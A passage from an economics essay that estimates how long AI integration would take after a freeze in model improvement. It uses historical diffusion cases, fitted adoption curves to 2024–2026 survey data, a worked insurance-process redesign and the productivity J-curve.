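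Their explanation is that tractors got much better and farm labour became more expensive. An index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the average real price rose only modestly. Real farm wages doubled between 1940 and 1950, which made horses expensive because they needed more labour. If wages had stayed at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s. When quality is held at its 1910 level instead, the model's prediction falls far short of the actual number of tractors, especially after 1940.

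Manuelli and Seshadri's result shows that a technology can take decades to spread without anyone being slow to adopt it. For many farms, the early tractor wasn't worth having. But the result doesn't prove that farmers had no trouble adjusting. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the value of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, so the test is how well the model fits the years between. They also averaged prices and wages over five years, which they say partly substitutes for the adjustment costs the model leaves out.

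The tractor's ceiling kept rising. In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross similarly found that early tractors spread rapidly in the few uses they suited, and reached other crops and kinds of field work only as the technology became more general.

When a technology keeps improving, the historical lag is longer than the time people need to adjust, because the amount they could usefully do with it keeps rising. Suppose that each year users close a fifth of the gap between what they do with a technology and the most that would be worthwhile. If that ceiling is fixed, they reach 90 percent of it in just over 10 years. Now suppose that the ceiling starts at 20, rises by 4 a year as the technology improves, and stops at 100 after 20 years. Users adjust at the same rate but take just over 23 years to reach 90. A historian who looked only at the final level would put the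 lag at 23 years, even though users would have reached 90 percent of the original, much lower ceiling in just over 10 if the technology had stopped improving at the start.

| | Ceiling | Years to reach 90% of the final ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Technology keeps improving | Rises from 20 to 100 | 23 |
| Technology frozen at the start | Stays at 20 | 10 |

So a freeze can leave an economy with far less AI use than it would otherwise have had, and still bring full integration sooner.

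The ceiling would still move somewhat during a freeze because wages would keep changing, as farm wages did. If wages rose 1.5 percent a year faster than prices, labour would cost 16 percent more in real terms after ten years, and some uses of AI that at first cost slightly more than they saved would become worthwhile. Falling wages would have the opposite effect. When real farm wages halved in the early 1930s, farmers had less reason to replace labour with tractors. AI could similarly slow its own spread if it pushed down the wages of the workers it competed with.

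### Investment after a freeze

A freeze would also affect the companies that pay for data centres. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* names better models and growing adoption as the two main causes of rising demand for computing. A freeze would largely remove the first. According to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are on course to invest roughly $700 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, mostly in data centres and chips. If investors stopped expecting better models, the companies would probably scale back those plans.

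Share prices would also be vulnerable. In The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond"…*, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the financial firm Apollo, warns that many AI shares could fall sharply if productivity gains take five years rather than five months. Nearly all the estimates of full integration collected earlier are five years or longer.

A crash might not slow integration for long. American telecommunications companies spent about $500 billion on networks in the late 1990s, and by 2001 less than a tenth of the fibre-optic cable they had laid was in use. Many of the companies went bankrupt, but their cables now carry internet traffic. A crash in AI could likewise leave firms plenty of cheap computing, although chips may not stay useful for as long as cables. Developers could also serve customers with the chips they no longer needed for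 training.

The more serious danger is that firms would lose the help they need. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* reports that smaller cloud companies were already struggling to raise money in November 2026, though the largest still could. If a supplier went bankrupt, its customers would have to move their systems elsewhere. AI companies might send fewer engineers to customers, and a recession could make those customers postpone projects that take years to pay for themselves. Invesco is more optimistic and expects existing models to get cheaper and adoption to keep growing, but it was considering a slowdown, which it doubted would go very far, rather than a permanent stop.

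A crash could therefore delay integration by a few years at first and then make it cheaper. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect, so it makes more sense to treat a crash as a separate risk than to adjust every historical lag for it.

### The part of a lag that carries over

The delays most likely to apply to frozen models are those that continued after a technology was good enough and cheap enough for a given user. They include the time it took to redesign work, train people, replace old equipment and change rules. Delays that ended because the technology improved should not carry over. The two kinds of delay are rarely easy to separate in historical cases, partly because users' experience helped manufacturers improve their machines.

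Electrification gives a rough range for the lag after a freeze. The earlier comparison gave 26 years to completion if AI's ceiling is high and 17 if it is low. The first period includes 14 years before power became cheap in about 1917, and the second includes 5. If factories had spent those early years only waiting for cheaper power, just the last 12 years of either period would apply to a freeze.

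That would remove too much, because by 1917 factories had already installed more than half of their eventual share of electric capacity, and they would have needed time to do that even if power had been cheap from the start. The part that carries over is therefore between 12 and 26 years for the high ceiling, and between 12 and 17 for the low one. Figures from larger samples probably also overstate how long people would need to adjust to a technology that had stopped improving, because they include technologies that improved as they spread. Manuelli and Seshadri cite one study of 21 innovations that took 15 years on average to go from 10 to 90 percent of their final level, and another of 265 in which most took between 15 and 30.

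## Fitting an adoption curve to current data

The history of electricity suggested that full integration might take between 12 and 26 years after a freeze. Another way to estimate the date is to measure how fast AI use has grown so far and extend that growth to an assumed ceiling. This requires a curve and at least two measurements of use.

### The logistic curve

The logistic curve used earlier had a ceiling of 1. With the ceiling written in, the formula is

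share(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Here *share(t)* is the level of use in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate, and *t₀* is the year use reaches half the ceiling. *r* and *t₀* replace *k* and *m* in the earlier formula. If *r* is 0.3, use grows by about 35 percent a year at first (e^0.3 = 1.35), then more slowly as it approaches the ceiling.

Rearranging the formula gives

ln(share ÷ (K − share)) = r(t − t₀).

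The left side compares the use people have already reached with the use still to come. At 10 percent of the ceiling the ratio is 1 to 9, so the left side equals −ln 9. At 90 percent the ratio is 9 to 1, so it equals ln 9. The difference is 2 ln 9, or ln 81, which is about 4.4. Since the left side rises by *r* every year,

years from 10% to 90% of K = ln 81 ÷ r ≈ 4.4 ÷ r.

The invented curve in earlier sections took 12 years to cover this distance, so its *r* was about 0.37. The ceiling, *K*, doesn't appear in this last formula, but we have to assume a value for it to work out *r* from data.

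### The Bass model

Growth on a logistic curve depends on existing users, so the curve can never start from zero. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model in 1969 that avoids this problem. It separates people who adopt a product independently, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, from people who imitate earlier adopters. If *F* is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

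new adopters per year, as a fraction of the eventual total = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The coefficient *p* measures independent adoption and *q* measures imitation. Suppose that 1,000 firms will eventually adopt AI, *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.4. At launch, firms adopt at a rate of 30 a year, all independently. Once 500 have adopted, the rate is (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 500, or 115 a year, of which imitation accounts for 100. Adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent of the total in about 9 years. If *p* were zero, the model would become a logistic curve with *r* = 0.4, and the same rise would take 11 years.

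The Bass model is the better choice for counting people or firms that each adopt a product once, if the product has a known launch date and some buyers adopt it without following others' example. This describes firms' first use of generative AI fairly well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and software companies have since added AI to products that many firms already had. The model suits working hours less well, because people who have started using AI can later increase or reduce their use. It also has three unknowns, so two observations can't determine *p* and *q* even if we assume a ceiling. The estimates below therefore use the logistic curve.

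### What the American surveys measure

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The Bureau has changed the question twice, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The second change followed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The table combines early figures from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) with later ones from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

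| When the Bureau asked | What it asked about | First result | Last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to November 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% | About 10% |
| 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI | 24.2% | 25.0% (latest) |

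The result for mid-June 2026 was 20.6 percent. The small dip in October probably doesn't mean that firms stopped using AI. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent when the new name appeared. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent.

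The Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick and colleagues used to find out which tasks people do with AI, collects answers from workers instead of firms. About 5,000 adults answer it online each quarter. They come from a commercial panel, not a random sample of the population, but Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match official employment statistics. Their figure for ChatGPT use is also close to that of a survey that sampled random addresses and included people without internet access.

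The next table uses three of the survey's series, all by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026): *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*; *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*; and, for computer and mathematical occupations, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*.

| Quarter | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Share of all working hours saved | Share of hours assisted in computer occupations |
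|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 31.0% | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7% | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | 2.2% | 15.1% |

The share of working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent across all occupations, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. This series runs from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Real-Time Population Survey* in ALFRED, an archive of economic data.

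The figures for hours are rough because workers choose from broad ranges. They report whether they used AI on one, several or all of their workdays, and whether they used it on each of those days for less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. The researchers take the midpoint between the lowest and highest weekly totals these answers allow. Someone who uses AI for 55 minutes on each of five workdays counts as using it for about 3 hours a week. If that person then uses it for 65 minutes a day, the figure jumps to 12.5 hours.

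The third source is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Klement's *High hopes* (2026) reports that only 7 percent used it for more than five hours.

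In the American and British surveys, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm who they are and don't pay them to take part. The researchers prefer this method because people may pretend to be executives to join paid online surveys.

A revised version from October 2026 gives a figure of 78 percent, as Orrell reports in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* (2026). The nine-point difference should not be read as growth over a few months, because the new version covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), while the earlier one covered four countries. Adoption can differ by more than nine points between countries. In its four-country version, NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives 78 percent for the United States and 59 percent for Australia. The British figures are more useful for measuring growth because the same survey was run twice.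 Klement reports that the share of British firms using AI rose from 61 percent in early 2025 to 71 percent in January 2026.

### Why the surveys disagree

At the end of 2025, AI adoption in the United States was 18 percent according to the Census Bureau, 41 percent according to workers and 78 percent according to executives. Allen (2026) compares the three in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* and thinks the biggest cause of the disagreement is probably what each survey counts. The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, and 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. These small firms provide only 27 percent of jobs, while the less than 1 percent of firms with at least 250 employees provide 56 percent. Large firms are more likely to use AI. The executive survey weights each firm by its number of employees, so its figure estimates the share of people who work at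 a firm that uses AI, even if they don't use it themselves.

But weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applies the same kind of weighting to the Bureau's own data, which raises the figure from 18 to 32 percent. That leaves 46 of the original 60 points unexplained.

Some of the rest must come from what people count as AI. The executives' figure of 78 percent includes other kinds of AI, such as machine learning for data processing, and falls to 54 percent for language models alone. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census may think only substantial use counts, because the original question was meant to exclude trivial uses. About a tenth of firms tell the Bureau they don't know. Executives should know more about their own firms, but they may feel pressure to say they use AI.

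The surveys differ less on how much people use AI. The executives' 1.5 hours would be just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week, and workers in general used AI for about 6 percent of their hours, a much smaller gap than the one between 18 and 78 percent. Hours of use are also closer to what we want to measure.

### The plateau of late 2025

In the autumn of 2025, AI adoption seemed to have stalled. A chart from Apollo, the financial firm, showed the share of large companies using AI falling from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* then estimated from Census data that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent. A curve fitted to those figures might have suggested that adoption was close to its ceiling.

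Both analyses used the old question about producing goods or services. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), that wording was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. Workers' answers showed no plateau. Between August and November 2025, the share using generative AI for their jobs rose by 3.4 percentage points, the largest quarterly increase in the series. Under the new Census question, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that used AI also rose, from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, by Willison's calculation.

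There may still have been a brief slowdown. Under the new wording, the share of all firms using AI rose by only 0.9 points between mid-November and late February, then by 6.4 points over the next seven months. Because the Bureau no longer asks the old question, we can't tell whether use in producing goods and services recovered at the same time. But the data don't support the idea that overall AI use had levelled off.

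### Estimating the date from working hours

To estimate when hours of use will reach 90 percent of the ceiling, start with the first and last observations: 4.1 percent in November 2024 and 6.3 percent in May 2026, a year and a half later. For the ceiling, use the low and high values estimated earlier, 15 and 50 percent of all work. Calling the two observations *s₁* and *s₂*, the logistic formula gives

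r = [ln(s₂ ÷ (K − s₂)) − ln(s₁ ÷ (K − s₁))] ÷ years between them.

With the low ceiling, this is

r = [ln(6.3 ÷ 8.7) − ln(4.1 ÷ 10.9)] ÷ 1.5 = (−0.323 + 0.978) ÷ 1.5 = 0.437.

The logarithm reaches ln 9, or 2.197, at 90 percent of the ceiling. Rising from −0.323 to that value at 0.437 a year takes (2.197 + 0.323) ÷ 0.437 = 5.8 years. The same calculation with the high ceiling gives 13 years.

| | Low ceiling (15%) | High ceiling (50%) |
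|---|---|---|
| Growth rate *r* | 0.437 | 0.319 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | 10.1 | 13.8 |
| Share of the ceiling reached in May 2026 | 42% | 13% |
| Years from May 2026 to 90% | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| Date | Early 2032 | Spring 2039 |

These dates are about 5 and 12 years after a freeze in December 2026. Five years is much shorter than the 12 to 17 years estimated from electrification for a low ceiling. Twelve years is at the bottom of the range for a high ceiling.

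These dates are sensitive to small errors in the surveys. The table below changes the last observation by half a percentage point in each direction. It also adds the same survey's figure of 5.7 percent for August 2025, quoted earlier.

| Observations used | Low ceiling | High ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% in November 2024, 6.3% in May 2026 | 2032 | 2039 |
| The same, with 5.8% in May 2026 | 2034 | 2042 |
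| The same, with 6.8% in May 2026 | 2030 | 2037 |
| 4.1% in November 2024, 5.7% in August 2025 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 5.7% in August 2025, 6.3% in May 2026 | 2037 | 2053 |

A difference of one percentage point in the last observation moves the later date by more than five years. An error of that size is plausible, since ten extra minutes a day can quadruple a worker's recorded hours. Answers can also vary widely in a smaller group. In computer occupations, hours of use fell from 11.9 to 9.7 percent in two quarters of 2025, then rose to 15.1 percent in the next two.

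The choice of period matters even more. AI use would approach the high ceiling in 2034 if we fit the curve to the data available in August 2025, but in 2053 if we fit it only to the following nine months. Hours of use grew by about a tenth in those nine months, while the share of workers using AI for their jobs grew by about a fifth. Newer users may use AI less until they get used to it, or the difference may be mostly noise. I would put more trust in the full year and a half than in either half, but not much.

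### Estimating the date from firm use

The same method works for the share of firms that use AI, but the ceiling has to be different. A firm counts as a user if it has a single task worth giving to AI, so the share of firms could end up far above the share of work. I use ceilings of 50 and 90 percent as illustrations. I take both observations from the second version of the Census question to avoid the changes in wording. The share was 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

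| | 50% of firms | 90% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate *r* | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Years from October 2026 to 90% of the ceiling | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Date | Start of 2030 | Late 2032 |

Even if the ceiling is nine-tenths of firms, firm use, which measures only adoption, would be nearly complete by late 2032, more than six years before hours of use reach 90 percent of their high ceiling.

These dates are also unstable. If the last observation had been the 20.6 percent from mid-June, the date for the 90 percent ceiling would have been spring 2035. Less than four more months of data moved that date over two years earlier.

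Firms' own plans offer a short-term check on the curve. In the survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 22 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. In July, a little under 22 percent of firms were using it. The plans were more accurate than any of these curves is likely to be, but firms can't say much about what they will be doing in 2035.

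### Trying to read the ceiling from the data

So far the ceiling has been an assumption. Three observations at equal intervals are enough to calculate it, because only one logistic curve passes through all of them. If *y₁*, *y₂* and *y₃* are 1 divided by each observation, then

1 ÷ K = (y₁y₃ − y₂²) ÷ (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂).

Figures from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, suit this test. In its member countries, 8.7 percent of firms used AI in 2023, 14.2 percent in 2024 and 20.2 percent in 2025. The formula gives a ceiling of 32 percent of firms. But look at what happens when the 2025 figure changes slightly:

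| Share of firms using AI in 2025 | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 19.2% | 25% |
| 20.2% (actual) | 32% |
| 21.2% | 46% |
| 22.2% | 88% |
| 23.2% | None; growth is not slowing at all |

Early in a technology's spread, adoption curves with very different ceilings are almost the same. They separate only when growth slows noticeably, and by then much of the adoption has already happened. According to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), the OECD projects that about 45 percent of all firms, and more than 80 percent of large ones, could be using AI by 2030, so it evidently doesn't expect firm use to level off at 32 percent.

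Fitting a curve doesn't test the ceilings used for hours, because the two observations are compatible with almost any ceiling above 6.3 percent, including 15 and 50 percent.

### Growth that came from better models

Like the historical lags, the growth rate so far partly reflects improvements in the technology, which a freeze would stop. If better models accounted for a third of the growth rate, the dates for hours would move from 2032 to 2035 with the low ceiling, and from 2039 to 2045 with the high one. The one-third figure is made up, since nobody has measured the real proportion. A freeze would also move the dates earlier to some extent, because people would no longer be waiting for better models.

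Two findings from Bick and colleagues suggest that much of the growth would continue. Experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and people whose work includes tasks where AI is popular are more likely to use it for their other tasks. Both findings fit a process in which workers learn AI for one obvious use and then find others. This could continue even if the models never changed, although the same patterns could arise if enthusiastic people use AI for everything.

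The other evidence is the ratio of hours saved to hours of use. In late 2024, workers reported saving 1.4 percent of all working hours while using AI in 4.1 percent, or about 21 minutes for each hour of use. By spring 2026 the figures were 2.2 and 6.3 percent, again about 21 minutes. If better models had made each hour of use much more valuable, this ratio should have gone up. It may have stayed level because people also gave AI jobs that suited it less well. The savings are also uncertain, since workers are guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. Either way, total savings grew because people used AI more.

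Better models also raise the ceiling, so use can grow while falling further behind it. Suppose the models of November 2024 were worth using for 30 percent of work and those of May 2026 for 50 percent. Use would have fallen from 14 to 13 percent of the ceiling, even though hours of use rose by half. A curve with a fixed ceiling would show steady progress over that period.

### When most firms say yes

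A curve fitted to yes-or-no answers also counts occasional users the same as daily users, which more years of data would not fix. The OECD's December 2026 survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries found that 60 to 75 percent of adults in most OECD and G20 countries used generative AI at least occasionally. Fewer than 10 percent used it for work every day, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

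Small businesses in a Goldman Sachs training programme are an extreme example. They are probably more ambitious than most, so they may show how other firms will answer in a few years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025 and 86 percent in 2026. The three-point formula gives a ceiling of about 90 percent, so by this measure adoption is already more than nine-tenths of the way to its ceiling. But only 15 percent of the firms said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

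## Adding time for reorganisation, law and safety

Judging by the adoption curves, people will be using AI for nearly all the work it suits by 2032 if the ceiling is low, or by 2039 if it is high. But those dates are only for hours of use. An insurer could have staff consult a model on every claim and still send each claim through the same departments, with the customer waiting as long as before. To integrate AI fully, the insurer would have to change that process, and in some fields governments would have to change the law.

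### Redesigning one insurance claim

Rivlin gives the example of a claim for a minor car accident. A claims handler might read the customer's report, ask for photographs, get a repair estimate and pass the file to a supervisor, who approves the payment. Adding a chatbot to summarise the report and draft the letters might take the insurer three months, mostly for security checks and some training. The handler would save time on each claim, but the file would still wait for the supervisor.

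In a redesigned process, a model would check the policy, assess the damage from the photographs and pay claims under $2,000 within minutes. People would handle claims that are larger, disputed or suspicious, and check a random sample of the rest. The table lists the work needed to move to this process, with durations invented for illustration.

| Step | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which claims the model may decide | 2 | – |
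| Wait for the next annual budget | 6 | Choosing claims |
| Connect and clean up policy, claims and repair-price records | 6 | Budget |
| Settle access rights, payment limits and who answers for mistakes | 4 | Budget |
| Create new jobs for handling exceptions and checking samples | 6 | Budget |
| Train staff | 2 | New jobs |
| Test the model on old claims | 3 | Records |
| Run it beside staff on new claims, without letting it pay | 6 | Test; payment limits |
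| Launch in stages, raising the payment limit each time | 6 | Trial run; training |
| Remove the old review steps | 3 | Launch |

These steps add up to 44 months, but the project takes 32 because the insurer can work on its records, payment limits and new jobs at the same time. The longest sequence of steps is choosing the claims, budgeting, working on the records, testing, doing the trial run, launching and removing the old steps.

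If software agents could connect the records and run the test instantly, they would remove nine months of work. The project would get only five months shorter, because the insurer would still need four months to settle the payment limits before the trial run. The trial run is also hard to speed up, since the insurer would discover some mistakes only when a customer complains or a repairer finds more damage.

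Suppose a large insurer has 40 processes to redesign, and its managers, lawyers and data staff can handle only a few projects at once. Later projects may go faster because they can reuse connections and rules from earlier ones.

| Projects at a time | Every project takes 32 months | Projects after the first batch take 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 years | 12 years |
| 10 | 11 years | 7 years |
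| 20 | 5 years | 4 years |

A firm can therefore need ten years or more even if each process takes less than three years to redesign. The total depends mainly on how many changes the firm can manage at once and how much work it can reuse.

Firms can redesign some processes while staff are still learning to use AI for others, so only some of these years should be added to the adoption dates. If each redesign came about three years after people began using AI for that work, the dates would move from 2032 to 2035 and from 2039 to 2042. The estimates based on electrification need a smaller addition, if any, because the period they draw on ends in 1929 and so already includes the decade when many factories reorganised.

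### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Suppose the insurer has 100 people who settle 100,000 small claims a year. For two years, ten of them work on the new process, so the department settles 90,000 claims a year and measured output per worker falls by 10 percent. In the third year the new process is ready, all 100 return to claims, and they settle 130,000.

During those two years, the ten people were developing a new way of handling claims, but neither the company's accounts nor the national statistics would normally record it as an asset. Measured productivity was therefore too low while they developed it and too high afterwards, when the department was using an asset that nobody had counted. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after the shape of its graph, which dips and then climbs. Economists call spending on training, software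 and new ways of working *complementary investment*, because the technology yields little without it.

For one type of equipment, their formula for the error in measured productivity growth is

true growth − measured growth = (*v* − 1) × *s* × (growth of investment − growth of the stock).

Here *v* is the value of everything the firm builds, recorded or not, per dollar of recorded investment, and *s* is recorded investment as a share of output. The stock is what firms have accumulated so far. Suppose firms invest two unrecorded dollars for each recorded one, so *v* is 3, and recorded investment is 1 percent of output. If investment is growing by 40 percent a year and the stock by 20 percent, the statistics understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.4 percentage points. If investment later grows by 5 percent a year and the stock by 15 percent, the statistics overstate productivity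 growth by 0.2 percentage points. When the two grow at the same rate, there is no error.

The unrecorded investment can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that stock markets valued firms at up to $12 more for each dollar of computer equipment they owned, though some of that premium may reflect that well-run firms bought more computers. The unrecorded investment can also continue for a long time. After adjusting for it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American total factor productivity 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Firms were evidently still building unrecorded assets around software 40 years after the first mass-market personal computers. But software kept improving throughout, so this doesn't show that firms would take 40 years to adjust to software that had stopped changing.

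The J-curve makes it harder to tell when integration is complete. The threshold chosen earlier is 90 percent of the long-run productivity gain, and official figures would understate progress towards it for as long as firms were investing heavily in reorganisation. So a few years of slow productivity growth after a freeze would be weak evidence that the long-run gain was small.

### What happened in American factories

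In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in individual businesses. They worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about uses of AI such as inspecting products, scheduling production and maintaining equipment. The data predate ChatGPT, so the study isn't about language models.

In a 2021 sample of about 28,500 factories, those that used more AI were slightly less productive than similar factories that used less. One standard deviation more AI use, roughly the gap between a typical factory and a fairly heavy user, was associated with 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity. Among about 55,000 other firms tracked from 2012 to 2017, the same difference in use was associated with a loss of around 2 percent. Firms that were using AI by 2017 and survived until 2021 then had faster growth in sales, employment and output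 per worker.

The study also estimates a much larger productivity loss, 44 percent, by comparing factories whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise with those whose managers didn't. This estimate applies to factories where heavy use of AI depended on having that expertise. They made up only about 3 percent of the sample and tended to have less digital information than other factories, so the estimate is a poor guide to the effect on typical adopters.

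McElheran and colleagues conclude that much of the dip was real disruption and not just a flaw in the statistics. Factories that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. The losses were concentrated in factories at least 25 years old. These factories also dropped management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline workers, and dropping them could explain about half of the loss. An old insurer might make a similar mistake if it abolished supervisors' reviews without finding out what else those reviews caught.

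The study doesn't show how long after adoption the upturn began, because it doesn't record when each firm adopted AI. If almost no firms used AI in 2012, as the researchers assume, the faster growth began within nine years of adoption. But faster growth after a dip doesn't mean that a firm has made up its losses, and the comparison leaves out firms that closed.

There is not yet a clear J-curve for generative AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports that American banks' returns were falling behind before the banks first mentioned generative AI in official filings, then jumped in the quarter of that first mention. The paper interprets this as a J-curve, but a bank can't redesign its work in three months. Banks may be more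 likely to announce AI projects when business is good.

### How far firms had got by 2026

A September 2026 McKinsey Global Institute report, summarised by The Tribune (2026), found that 89 percent of organisations used AI in at least one business function and that 46 percent had moved beyond pilots. Outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter had redesigned their workflows around AI. The rest had added it to existing processes. McKinsey sells advice on reorganisation, so it has an interest in reporting a gap between adopting AI and redesigning work around it, but other surveys have found one too.

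*AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* (ICTbusiness, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's annual survey, 44 percent of organisations using AI were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38 percent a year earlier. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, that growth would bring the share to 90 percent in 2036. This is four to six years later than the dates estimated earlier for firm use in the United States, and even then many firms would have only started to scale AI, not finished. The estimate is rough because it rests on two observations from an online survey whose respondents may differ from year to year.

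The tools that firms have scaled most are those that require the least reorganisation. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* reports that 47 percent of respondents in the same survey said their organisation was scaling chatbots, but only about two in ten said the same of agents. By department, the share scaling agents ranged from 12 percent in IT to 3 percent in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But the time people save on their own tasks may not increase their employer's output if the work then waits for the same approval as before.

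Small firms may be moving even more slowly. In August 2026, 15 percent of businesses in Goldman Sachs' training programme had fully integrated AI. Goldman Sachs' *Ninety-three percent report positive business impact* (2026) gives 14 percent for a survey that ended in early February. If both figures cover all respondents, full integration barely rose in half a year. The firms judged for themselves what "fully integrated" meant, and owners may raise their standard as they learn what AI can do. The Tribune also reports that 84 percent of the owners using AI had not changed their workforce because of it, and that 74 percent had no formal policy on how employees should use it.

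Usage records avoid the problem of people misjudging how much they use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data on organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large customers. The amount of text the product generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had it in June 2025, the amount rose almost fourfold, so they accounted for about half of the growth.

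The fourfold growth in nine months may not show how quickly firms can deepen their use. Use began growing faster in early 2026 among both old and new customers, so Chatterji and colleagues think the cause was probably something that affected all customers rather than each firm's gradual learning. If it was a better model, such growth would not happen again once AI stopped improving. The extra text may also reflect longer answers rather than more work.

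In these firms' records, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average. The people with the most practice therefore tend to have little authority to redesign a process. Public companies that had spent more per employee on management, sales and administration were more likely to adopt the product, although the link was weaker outside technology and research-heavy industries. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, conclude that firms are still learning where AI belongs in their work, but their data don't measure whether firms have changed their routines.

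### When new firms replace slow ones

An economy can finish integrating AI even if some firms never reorganise, as long as those firms shrink or close. The computing era is a rough guide to how fast that could happen. By 1998, firms founded since 1978 had 42 percent of American payroll jobs, so the older firms' share had shrunk by about 2.7 percent a year (0.973^20 ≈ 0.58).

If some firms refused to integrate AI and all the others integrated it fully, the economy would reach the 90 percent mark when the refusing firms' share of jobs fell to about a tenth. The table shows how long that would take at the rate of the computing era and at twice that rate.

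| Share of jobs in firms that never reorganise | Years to fall to 10%, at 2.7% a year | At twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 7 |
| 20% | 25 | 13 |
| 30% | 40 | 20 |

Turnover can replace a few firms that don't adopt AI, but it is far too slow if many don't. The faster rate is plausible where AI gives competitors a large cost advantage. The manufacturing study is some evidence for this, because young firms lost less from adopting AI and grew more afterwards. Large firms that adopt early can also take customers from smaller ones, so the replacements needn't be start-ups.

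Competition works less well in fields where it is hard for new organisations to enter or for existing ones to fail. A new insurer or bank needs a licence and a lot of capital, and a tax office has no competitors. In those fields, integration depends mostly on whether existing organisations change.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

The best-known argument that all this will take decades is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI, however important, will affect the economy through the same slow steps as earlier general-purpose technologies, and that something different limits the speed of each step. The table is adapted from Narayanan's slides of the same name, which are based on the essay.

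| Stage | Example from software | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials with professionals | Making a capable model reliable in real conditions |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product well and safely |
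| Adaptation | Software made to order for each person or team | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

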